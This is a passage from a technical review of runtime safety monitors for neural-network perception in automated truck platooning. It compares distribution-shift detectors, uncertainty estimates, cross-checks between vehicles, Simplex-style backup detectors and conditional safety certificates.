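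The test was also easier than real driving. A batch counted as bad only if the classifier got all 120 frames wrong, and as good if it got at least 96 right. A batch with half its frames wrong counted as neither, though that many errors would be serious on the road. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) confirms on overhead images that larger batches detect a shift more often, and warns that slow detectors may be of limited use on drones.

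Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) say in *Q-SafeML* that tuning SafeML's thresholds remains a challenge. They also describe SafeML as one of the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning.

### Why pixel colours are a poor guide to meaning

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the input's appearance changes but its meaning does not (e.g. a speed sign at dusk), from semantic shift, where the meaning changes (e.g. a kind of sign the network has never learned).

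The Wasserstein distance between the colour values of two images is a poor measure of whether a sign has changed. If a cloud lowers every brightness value by 0.1, the distance is exactly 0.1, although the sign may be as readable as before. Randomly shuffling the pixels of the original photograph destroys the sign, but the distance is zero because the image still contains the same values. A 30 sign and an 80 sign present a milder version of this problem, since both have a red ring, a white background and black digits.

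The 2021 version compares each pixel position separately, which solves the shuffling problem but requires the signs to line up. If a sign sits two pixels further left than in the training images, the monitor compares its red edge with the background in those images.

In a platoon, a batch of 120 images of the same trailer varies far less than training data with thousands of vehicles, so the two distributions will differ even when the network is working perfectly. The developer would have to store separate reference data for close following, and probably for different trailers.

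The usual remedy is to compare the network's internal features instead of pixels. Each layer computes new values from the previous layer's, and later layers tend to respond more to shapes and objects than to brightness. In the 2023 study, Farhad and colleagues compressed the 100 values of a late layer into 11 combinations that kept at least 85% of the variation. Comparing these combinations separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than comparing pixels did, and it was faster.

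They also replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate. They fitted the curve using batches they made with known proportions of images that the network had read correctly and incorrectly, many with artificial fog or frost. A vehicle could then accept a 40% error rate in one situation and require a much lower one near a school.

Thresholds tuned on one kind of shift can transfer badly to another. The older thresholds came from an experiment that left one class of sign out of the training data. On the foggy and frosted signs, the old Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rejected 89 batches, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97 bad ones. A retuned version rejected nothing and missed 104. With the new curve and a limit of 0.4, the monitor rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. The number of bad batches differs somewhat between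 these results, so only the large differences are meaningful. When blur replaced fog and frost, the monitor with the new curve and a limit of 0.5 still missed no bad batches, but 5 of its 13 rejections were wrong.

Other monitors use internal features without waiting for a batch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* lists methods that measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It also lists autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe a simpler method that records which neurons were active during training and counts how many differ on the road. *TRIM* (2026) tracks activation statistics over time for three-dimensional object detection, which is closer to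 a following vehicle's task than reading signs.

All feature-based methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. If the network does not represent the differences between a motorcycle and the dark doors of a trailer, its features for the two scenes may be nearly identical, and the monitor will not raise an alarm. A pixel monitor might at least detect the change in colour.

### Confidence and why it can mislead

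A classifier normally reports a confidence for each class. It computes a raw score $z_i$ for class $i$ and converts the scores into values that add up to 1:

$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$

A network whose only classes are speed signs must therefore divide all its confidence among speed signs, even if the image shows an advertisement. Its confidence also depends on the size of the scores. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first gets 73%, but if they score 10 and 5, it gets 99.3%. Training keeps the scores sensible for familiar images but doesn't limit them for unfamiliar ones, which can produce very large scores and so very high confidence. As the 2023 SafeML study points out, the confidence comes from the same training data as the answer, so it can inherit the same biases.

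Better methods separate two kinds of uncertainty. Model uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, so more data would reduce it. Data uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when a car is so far away that only three lidar pulses hit it, and more training would not help.

One way to estimate model uncertainty uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons for each image so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, and the computer runs the same image through the network many times, each time with different neurons off. If the outputs disagree, the training data did not settle the answer. A common measure of the disagreement is

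$I = H(\bar{p}) - \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$

where $p_t$ is the output of pass $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $T$ passes, and the entropy $H$ measures how undecided an output is. Suppose the network has to decide whether a car is in the gap. If every pass gives 50%, then $I$ is zero, because the passes agree that the image is ambiguous. If half the passes give 95% and half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but $I$ is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Rahman and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which this measure was a promising early sign that a self-driving car was about to crash.

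The repeated passes add delay. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten in sequence take 200, during which the truck travels 4.4 metres. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware.

For data uncertainty, developers can add an output with which the network predicts its own noise level. When it estimates a distance $\hat{y}$ and the true distance is $y$, a common training penalty is

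$L = \dfrac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$

A large predicted noise $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a wrong distance, but the second term penalizes predicting large noise everywhere. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the network's typical error on similar inputs. Estimating $\sigma$ takes only one pass through the network. Rahman and colleagues describe a lidar vehicle detector that combines both methods, with dropout for model uncertainty and an extra output layer for data uncertainty.

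Neither method prevents confident errors. The dropout passes share most of their weights and all of their training data, so they can agree on a wrong answer. The predicted noise is itself an output of the network and can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the predicted distance. Training several networks separately and comparing their outputs does well in the method comparisons that Rahman and colleagues review, but Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments showed that the errors of separately trained networks can be strongly correlated.

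Missed objects are the more serious problem for a following vehicle. A detector reports confidence only for the objects it detects, so if it misses a motorcycle, there is no confidence value to check. Some researchers train a second network to predict where the detector is likely to miss something, but this requires a large collection of the detector's past misses.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that a network's output is wrong without using the network's own confidence. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its three layers. Model fit covers errors the network makes even under good conditions, which ordinary testing can measure. Input quality covers problems such as rain, blur and darkness. Scope compliance covers the possibility that the input is out of scope, which a GPS position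 can help detect.

For input quality, the developer records the factors that affect it for every test image. A decision tree then uses these factors to divide the images into groups with similar error rates, for example by the amount of rain and then by the size of the sign. Each group gets an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence. On the road, the wrapper measures the same factors, finds the matching group and reports that group's bound.

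Suppose the network makes no errors on 3,000 test images in clear daylight and none on 150 in heavy rain. By the calculation in the previous section, the upper bounds on its error rate at 95% confidence are about 0.1% and 2%. The network may be just as good in rain, but the wrapper gives a higher bound because the developer has much less evidence. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the vehicle is out of scope, and the wrapper treats every out-of-scope case as an error, the totals are about 0.6% and 2.5%.

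The wrapper's bound is easier to use in a safety case than a statistical distance, because it is a probability with a stated level of confidence. Kläs and colleagues would keep detectors such as SafeML out of a safety case's calculations. Aslansefat and colleagues compared SafeML with the wrapper on five safety-critical classes of sign and found that SafeML's Wasserstein estimate came closest to the true accuracy in three. But they used the wrapper's bound at 99.99% confidence, which is supposed to lie below the true accuracy. Closeness is therefore the wrong test, because an estimate that is close but too high is more dangerous than one that is too low.

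A wrapper's main weakness is that it uses only the factors the developer chose to measure. If the developer left out dirt on the lens, an image from a dirty lens gets the same bound as one from a clean lens. The tree also creates artificial jumps, since a tiny increase in rain can move an image into a group with a much higher bound. The 2022 study explores ways to soften these boundaries. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) combines successive readings of traffic signs, which improved both the accuracy and the uncertainty estimates. Combining readings adds a few frames of delay, and it helps less when the same obstruction spoils every frame.

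### Readable rules for unreliable conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns when a network is unreliable and represents this in a form people can read. It uses eight descriptions of each image: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, whether the image is blurry, whether it is low in contrast, and scores for brightness, clearness and contrast.

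The learning program groups similar conditions around a typical example, or prototype. Each group has a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, then perception is reliable" (or unreliable). The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to a group to a degree:

$\mu(o) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \|o-p\|^2/\sigma^2}$

Here $o$ describes the current conditions, $p$ is the prototype and $\sigma$ sets the width of the group. An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of $\sigma$ has a membership of 0.5. The program learns from one image at a time, so the developer can update the rules after retraining the network.

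Salvi and colleagues applied this to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, with 6,127 driving images for learning and 2,626 for testing. The program found ten groups, two of them unreliable. One was a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast, and the other was a city street under an overcast daytime sky. They listed both as exclusions in the operating conditions. Unlike a list of Wasserstein distances, these exclusions are in a form that an engineer can review and a regulator can read.

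It performed poorly as a runtime monitor. The table gives each result as a share of the test images within the permitted conditions. The detector made at least one error in about 40% of these images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
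| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the errors. It rarely disturbed the vehicle, mainly because it rarely raised an alarm. Its alarms were right 55% of the time, compared with the 41% expected from random alarms. In a second test, which counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision, it caught none, but this result is uncertain because there were probably only about 11 such images. The neural network caught most of these cases but raised false alarms on 77% of images.

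Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increases safety more than others do while keeping the system available. Their results support only the claim about availability. They argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions, but the detector still makes errors in 40% of images, so a monitor has many errors left to catch. More likely, weather, light and road type are poor predictors of which images the detector will get wrong. The rules look more useful for deciding where a platoon may drive than for supervising the network second by second.

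### The methods compared

The delays in the table leave out computing time unless it is the main cost.

| Method | Input | Delay | What the developer needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML, one image | Pixel colours | One frame | Training data stored by class, a threshold | Same colours with a different meaning; false alarms from changes of light |
| SafeML, batch | Pixels or features of 15 to 120 images | 0.5 to 4 s at 30 frames per second | The same, plus a sample size | Sudden or brief failures |
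| Feature distance, one image | Values inside the network | One frame | Access to the network, stored features | Differences the network has learned to ignore |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Outputs of repeated passes | Several passes, unless parallel | A network trained with dropout | Passes that agree on a wrong answer; missed objects |
| Learned noise output | An extra output of the network | One pass | Retraining with a different penalty | Unfamiliar inputs; missed objects |
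| Uncertainty wrapper | Measured conditions, location | One frame, or several if it combines readings | Test images with recorded conditions | Factors nobody measured |
| Fuzzy rules | Weather, road, time of day, image quality | One frame | Images labelled with conditions and the network's errors | Errors in conditions that are usually reliable |

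## Monitors that check perception against independent evidence

SafeML and similar monitors are likely to miss errors on images that look familiar. Another approach compares the network's output with evidence that doesn't come from the network, such as a second sensor, a radio message or the laws of motion. If the camera software puts the leader 20 metres ahead and a radar puts it 12 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong, however normal the image looks. The value of the comparison depends on how independent the two sources are.

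### Measuring the gap from both ends

In a platoon the vehicle ahead can help with the check. Suppose the leader's trailer has a rear-facing radar, and the leader sends its readings to the follower by radio. Both trucks now measure the same gap, and the follower raises an alarm if

$|d_F - d_L| > \epsilon$

where $d_F$ is the follower's measurement, $d_L$ is the leader's, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.28 metres. A tolerance of three standard deviations, or 0.85 metres, would easily catch a constant error of 8 metres, which the trucks' speeds can't reveal.

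A tolerance of 0.85 metres (three standard deviations) is too strict for ten comparisons a second. Normally distributed errors exceed it about once in 370 comparisons, which would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Raising the tolerance to five standard deviations (1.4 metres) would reduce this to about one in 48 hours of driving. Requiring three disagreements in a row would also work, but it would delay the alarm by 0.2 seconds, nearly half of the 0.45 seconds available to a follower at 10 metres. Real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so false alarms would be more common than calculated here.

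Old messages can make correct measurements disagree or hide a camera error. If the trucks are closing at 6 m/s and the leader's reading is 0.3 seconds old, the measurements differ by 1.8 metres even though both were correct when taken. The follower can avoid this by comparing the leader's reading with its own from the same moment. More dangerously, if the link freezes and the follower keeps using the last message, an old reading of 12 metres will agree with a camera estimate stuck at 12 metres while the true gap shrinks to 8 metres. The follower therefore has to discard messages above a certain age.

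Comparing two measurements also can't show which one is wrong. *Cooperative Vehicle Speed Fault Diagnostics and Correction* (2017) describes a way to find the faulty vehicle in a larger group. Each vehicle compares its speed relative to every other vehicle with the accumulated difference in their accelerations and with the rate at which the distance between them changes. If the figures disagree for only one other vehicle, that vehicle's speed is faulty, but if they disagree for nearly all of them, the vehicle's own speed is faulty. A two-truck platoon has only one other vehicle to compare with, so this method can't identify which truck is faulty. The follower could act on the shorter gap, which protects it from hitting the truck ahead but may make it brake needlessly in front of a truck behind.

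Slow faults leave more evidence than sudden ones. In a simulation of roadside radars, *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) rotated one radar slightly out of alignment. That radar's miss rate rose because it no longer detected some vehicles near the edge of the road that its neighbour still detected. A platoon could keep similar statistics to find a misaligned camera, but they would accumulate too slowly to help with a sudden error.

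*An Extendable Maneuver Management Framework with Fault-Tolerant Mechanism for Vehicle Platoon Control* (2022) simulated a radio failure and, separately, a radar failure in one vehicle. In both cases the system detected the failure and kept the platoon safe until a driver could take over. But the failed radio sent only zeros, and the failed radar reported a very large distance. These are among the easiest failures to detect, and an error of a few metres would have been a better test.

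Measuring the gap from both trucks has limitations. Spray can impair both sensors at once, and if both trucks use similar networks, they may make the same mistake. A rear-facing radar could detect a motorcycle between the trucks, which the leader's speed and position reports can't reveal. But it couldn't detect a deer about to run into the gap from the side. Carriers also swap trailers often, so every trailer would need the sensor.

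### Using what other road users detect

Vehicles can also exchange lists of the objects they detect, which may include road users that have no radio. European standards already define the messages for this. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these lists to check each vehicle's perception as it drives. The monitor collects lists from nearby vehicles and roadside sensors, matches the entries that describe the same object, and merges them into a common model of the road. It then compares each vehicle's own list with that model. If four participants report a cyclist and one vehicle doesn't, that vehicle has probably missed the cyclist, and a fallback system can take control of it.

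So far this is only a concept. Castelino and colleagues plan to test it in a simulator by introducing errors such as missed objects, but they report no results. They also leave several design questions open, including where the monitor should run. A monitor in a roadside computer would be independent of the vehicle's hardware, but it would receive only the data that the vehicle sends, and with a delay. A monitor on board has access to more data but has to share the vehicle's computing power without disturbing the system it checks.

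Message delay also makes it harder to match objects reported by different sources. A car at 80 km/h moves 6.7 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the monitor has to predict where each reported object is now. A poor prediction can make one car look like two, or hide the fact that one source missed it. Ignoring late messages would make the shared model more accurate, but could remove the only report of a hazard.

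For a platoon, the main benefit would be letting followers learn of objects hidden by the trailer ahead. Comparing lists works less well because several participants must be able to see the same place. If a motorcycle is between two trucks, they may be the only trucks that can detect it. If a roadside sensor reports the motorcycle, followers that share a network should not outvote the sensor.

### Physical limits and a lidar grid

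A following vehicle can check some of its perception without radio. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two simple checks. The first divides the area around the vehicle into half-metre squares and marks those where the lidar has hit an obstacle. If a reported object covers no marked square, it may be a phantom. If a marked square lies outside every reported object, perception has missed something or put it in the wrong place.

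The second check uses the laws of motion. The monitor calculates an object's acceleration and turning rate from two successive reports, and predicts where the object should be. An acceleration beyond 7 m/s², or a position too far from the prediction, means one of the reports is probably wrong. An estimated gap that jumps from 12 to 20 metres in a tenth of a second would fail this check.

Buerkle and colleagues added known errors to accurate object lists, mostly in a simulator. The table gives the smallest error their checks could reliably detect.

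| Error | Lidar grid | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | 0.7 m | not detected |
| Brief position error | about 0.7 m | about 0.4 m, if errors are rare |
| Constant speed error | not detected | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | not detected | 2 m/s |

In recorded lidar data from real roads, the grid caught about 90% of the larger position errors but could not check hidden objects. It works reliably only when perception places an object too far away, which is the dangerous direction. Both checks took less than 20 milliseconds on average on a low-power processor of a type that could be certified for safety functions.

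A position error of 0.7 metres would be tolerable in most platoons, since a truck at 80 km/h covers that distance in 0.03 seconds. The limit for constant speed errors is much too high, since 6 m/s was the entire closing speed at impact in the earlier example of a follower that braked one second late. The leader can send its speed by radio, but a car that cuts in usually can't.

### Rules about consecutive images

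Engineers can also write down what a sensible sequence of outputs looks like. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such rules as each image arrives. The rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold before, after or until something else. One of them reads, in plain English:

*If the detector reports an object with more than 80% confidence, and the object is away from the edges of the image, then the detector must have reported the same object in the previous image with more than 70% confidence.*

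Without the exception for the edges, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever a car drove into view. A second rule requires the box around an object to overlap its previous box by at least 30%, since vehicles don't jump across the image.

As written, the first rule detects objects that appear from nowhere. A follower would need the reverse rule even more. Under that rule, a vehicle detected with high confidence away from the image's edges must be detected again in the next image. At 30 frames per second, this could raise an alarm within 0.03 seconds of the leader vanishing from the detector's output. The simulated lidar attacks described earlier caused collisions when the lead vehicle vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, so an alarm that early would leave time to act.

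Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a simulator with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. With ten objects in view, each rule took about 0.6 milliseconds to check. They measured only computing time, so it is unclear how many errors the rules catch or how often they raise false alarms. Detectors often lose an object for a single frame, so false alarms could be frequent. The rules also can't detect a consistent error, such as a motorcycle that the network never detects or a leader that always appears 8 metres too far away, because neither error makes an object vanish or move abruptly.

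Some newer monitors are less independent because they contain a learned component, which can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules about how closely the current image resembles reference photographs, as measured by a pretrained network. An engineer could then specify "close behind a trailer" with a few pictures, although the tests involved robot arms rather than vehicles. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a monitor that was too slow to run on the road until its developers trained a network to approximate its last three stages.

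### Perception contracts

The checks described so far raise an alarm but do not supply a better estimate. Research on perception contracts aims to keep the vehicle safe even when the estimate is wrong. A contract $M$ maps each true state $x$ of the vehicle and its surroundings to a set $M(x)$ of outputs that the network might produce. The network's actual output must always lie in this set, a condition called conformance, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever output in the set it receives.

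Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such approximations from data and safety requirements. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts*, generated contracts automatically for a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. These contracts help to prove safety before deployment. They are no direct use on the road, because the vehicle knows the network's output $y$ but not the true state. The vehicle needs the reverse:

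$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$

An inverse perception contract gives the set of true states that could have produced a perception output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) proposed learning such sets from data in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use them in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* to correct a network while the vehicle drives. The 2026 work is probably older than its date suggests, since an anonymous draft with the same results appears to have been online by September 2024.

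Suppose the network reports a gap of 20 metres, and in earlier driving it did so when the true gap was anywhere from 12 to 22 metres. The correction passes 12 metres to the controller, because that is the most dangerous possibility. In general it selects

$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in M^{-1}(y) \cap R} J(x)$

where $J$ scores the danger of each state, and $R$ contains the states from which the vehicle can still stay safe. Miao and colleagues prove that the vehicle remains safe if the true state is always in the set and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

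The second assumption is reasonable for a car with nothing close behind it. In a platoon it can fail, because if the follower brakes hard for a reported gap of 3 metres when the real gap is 10, the next truck may hit it. The correction also lengthens the gaps. If the real gap could be 10 metres when the reported gap is 12, a follower with a target of 10 metres will stay at a reported 12.

### The car-following test

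Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to follow another and stay in its lane, using one neural network to detect the lead car and another to detect the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks alone, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the lead car or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. With the correction, the scenarios the car completed took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

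In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point fallen outside the learned set, according to the logs. Miao and colleagues had trained a Bayesian neural network to produce the sets, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving. The weights of such a network are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so repeated runs give a range of answers. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, short of the 100% that the proof of safety requires.

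Missing the true state may not be the whole explanation, however. The failures divide very unevenly between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe with the networks alone | Made safe | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 | 0 |

All three used the same perception, correction and speed control. This suggests that many of the failures were lane departures, and that some controllers can recover from a bad estimate when others cannot. Miao and colleagues don't report how many failures were collisions with the lead car, which would matter most for a platoon.

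The correction also does not use a second sensor. It relies on a record of the network's past errors, so it is weakest when the network fails in a new way. It would need separate data for a trailer that fills the image at 10 metres.

### A simple detector that can override the network

If a second perception system is simple enough, engineers can prove what it will detect. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to obstacle detection. It is named after the Simplex architecture in control engineering, which pairs a powerful but unproven controller with a simple, verified one that takes over when necessary.

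The backup detector designed by Bansal and colleagues uses lidar and contains no neural network. It compares the points where neighbouring laser beams land, starting with the lowest. On a flat road, a line between two such points is nearly level, but on the back of a vehicle it is steep. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector marks an obstacle. It can't tell a car from a crate, but the vehicle should avoid both anyway. Bansal and colleagues use the geometry of the beams to derive how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the detector to be certain to find it.

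The software then checks whether the network's list contains every obstacle that the lidar detector has found. If one is missing and the vehicle might hit it, the software applies the brakes. The guarantee holds up to a speed of

$v_{max} = \sqrt{(bL)^2 + 2bD} - bL$

where $b$ is the vehicle's braking, $L$ is the processing delay, and $D$ is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. In their simulation, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² with a delay of 0.01 seconds has a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a $D$ of about 21 metres. With the same $D$, a truck that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.3 seconds would have a limit of about 51 km/h.

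In 16 real clear-weather recordings from Waymo's public dataset, 7,565 labelled objects posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison with the labels confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them. Bansal and colleagues examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found these too, and that inaccurate labels explained most of the mismatches. In simulations where the car approached a stationary vehicle at less than the speed limit, the system did as well as a car that braked from the start.

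The guarantee does not carry over to a platoon. It covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, provided the vehicle first detects them with enough room to stop. A follower at 80 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop and has only 10. The leader is moving away while it drives, but the follower can still hit it if the leader brakes. The backup could still brake sooner than a network that no longer detects the leader, so it may reduce the damage.

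Mounting the lidar high creates another problem, because the method needs at least one beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's cars, where the lidar is about 2.2 metres above the ground, the lowest beam lands 6.7 metres away, and the test left out 5,194 objects closer than that. On a truck's roof, 4 metres up, the same beam would land about 12 metres away, too far to hit the road in front of a trailer 10 metres ahead. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding lower sensors, which would probably solve this. Spray is harder to deal with, because the proof assumes that nothing in the air blocks the beams.

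Their analysis also puts no limit on false detections. If the lidar detector mistakes spray for an obstacle, the network's list will not contain it, and the truck will brake hard in front of the truck behind it.

### Letting the monitor use the network's lane lines

The lidar detector has no information about lanes, so it may stop the vehicle for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets this backup use the network's lane lines. The vehicle still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane. Safety designers normally forbid a monitor to use unverified outputs, because an error in them could disable both the monitor and the system it checks.

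The paper represents the software as a graph in which arrows show how errors can spread, and it allows the backup to use an output if no path connects that output with the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition, according to the paper. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one error there could make both the detector and its backup miss an obstacle. The paper leaves functions that come after the detector for future work.

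Bansal and colleagues argue that using the lane lines does not weaken the original guarantee, which applies only when obstacle detection fails alone. A vehicle with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway. If both functions fail, Synergistic Simplex is somewhat riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose lane errors and obstacle errors each have a 50% chance of directly causing unsafe driving, and a lane error also has a 50% chance of misleading the backup. When both errors occur, the probability of unsafe driving is 75% without a backup, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

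To test what using lane lines adds, Bansal and colleagues replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the network behaved as if there were no obstacle. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

| System | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | finished 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | no collisions, always stopped | finished 1 of 10 |
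| Synergistic Simplex | no collisions, always stopped | finished 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulator, the backup passed the position of the missed obstacle to the route planner, and the vehicle drove around it and finished in 29 of 39 runs. A follower in a platoon would seldom have room to do this.

Two functions can meet the condition of having no path between them in the graph and still fail together, for instance when spray covers the camera. In these experiments, a single end-to-end driving model supplied both the lane lines and the obstacle detections. Platooning makes joint failures more likely, because the trailer ahead hides both the lane lines and the obstacles beyond it. The paper assumes that lane detection is correct, sensors never fail and obstacles don't move.

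The simulated lidar also delivered only two readings a second, too few for a vehicle following at 10 metres. This rate is a simulator setting, and a faster lidar would remove the problem.

### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Certified Control* that a monitor with its own simple perception would brake too often. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They think a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements, because distinguishing a snowflake from an obstacle takes complicated software. Perception Simplex's results with an obstacle in the next lane support their argument.

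Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, has to submit a certificate with every proposed action. To continue straight ahead, it submits a selection of lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent or alter them. The monitor makes three checks:

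- Every point lies beyond the vehicle's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- No space between neighbouring points is large enough to hide an obstacle above a chosen size.

In snow, the controller leaves out the points it attributes to snowflakes, and enough others usually remain. If it wrongly leaves out the points on a fallen branch, the resulting gap causes the monitor to reject the certificate. Jackson and colleagues demonstrated both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code and made it unnecessary to verify 2,162 lines of controller software. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly, and used an automatic solver to confirm that certificates with up to 100 points imply a clear road.

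The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. It also stops the vehicle, even on an empty road, if a fault keeps the controller from producing a valid certificate. But its approach to snow would be useful behind a truck, where the controller could leave out spray in the same way.

The first check rules out platooning. The trailer ahead reflects the laser at 10 metres, well within the stopping distance, so no accurate selection of points could pass.

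Engineers could replace the stopping distance with the shorter RSS distance (6.7 metres for two trucks with equal brakes and a response time of 0.3 seconds), so a 10-metre gap would pass. The certificate would then need signed evidence of the leader's speed and braking ability, which would make safety depend on the radio link. It would also have to show that the vehicle at 10 metres is the leader. If a car that can brake at 9 m/s² has cut in, the required distance is about 20 metres, and the monitor would have to detect the cut-in without a neural network of its own.

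## Conditional safety certificates and degraded driving modes

When a following truck's radio link weakens or spray covers its camera, its software has to determine whether the truck may stay 10 metres behind the leader and, if not, how to drive instead. Engineers can work out the answer for each combination of conditions before they release the truck, so on the road the software only has to check which conditions hold.

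### Finishing certification on the road

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed completing part of a system's certification while it operates. Before deployment, engineers prove a statement of the form

$A_1, \dots, A_n, S \vdash R$

Under a conditional safety certificate, the design $S$ is proven to meet the requirement $R$ as long as the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ are true. For a following truck, $R$ might be that it never hits the truck ahead, and one assumption might be that radio messages arrive within 0.3 seconds. A monitor checks the assumptions during the drive. If any assumption is false, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though a crash may not happen.

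Rushby meant this as an addition to ordinary certification. Critical software usually meets its written requirements, so he expected most of its failures to come from false assumptions. Some assumptions are hard to monitor. In 2005 a Boeing 777's autopilot put the aircraft through a series of wild movements near Perth, Australia, because a sensor unit was sending the autopilot essentially random data. The unit's restart software assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. To check that assumption, a monitor would have had to detect every faulty accelerometer, which is not always feasible.

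The response to an alarm can also do more harm than the fault. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a loss of control, the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The display software treated this rate as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments. A follower could similarly discard correct readings when it most needs to brake. The motion check by Buerkle and colleagues treats an acceleration beyond 7 m/s² as a probable perception error, but a truck that runs into a stationary vehicle slows much harder than that.

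Rushby also points out that a diagnosis only has to be precise enough to select a response. For jet engines there were four responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. A follower also has few options, so it needs to determine whether the camera or the radio has failed, which call for different responses, but not whether mud or spray is blocking the camera.

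### Certificates that trucks can exchange

Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) apply this idea to machines from different manufacturers that meet for the first time on the road. Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that developed them, explains on its *ConSerts* page that nobody can complete a safety case in advance for a group of systems that forms during operation. The early paper *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* gives communication between cars as an example.

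The number of combinations is the main difficulty. If any of 20 truck models can lead or follow, there are 400 possible pairs, and new models keep appearing. With ConSerts, each manufacturer certifies only its own truck, and the certificate specifies what that truck needs from a partner.

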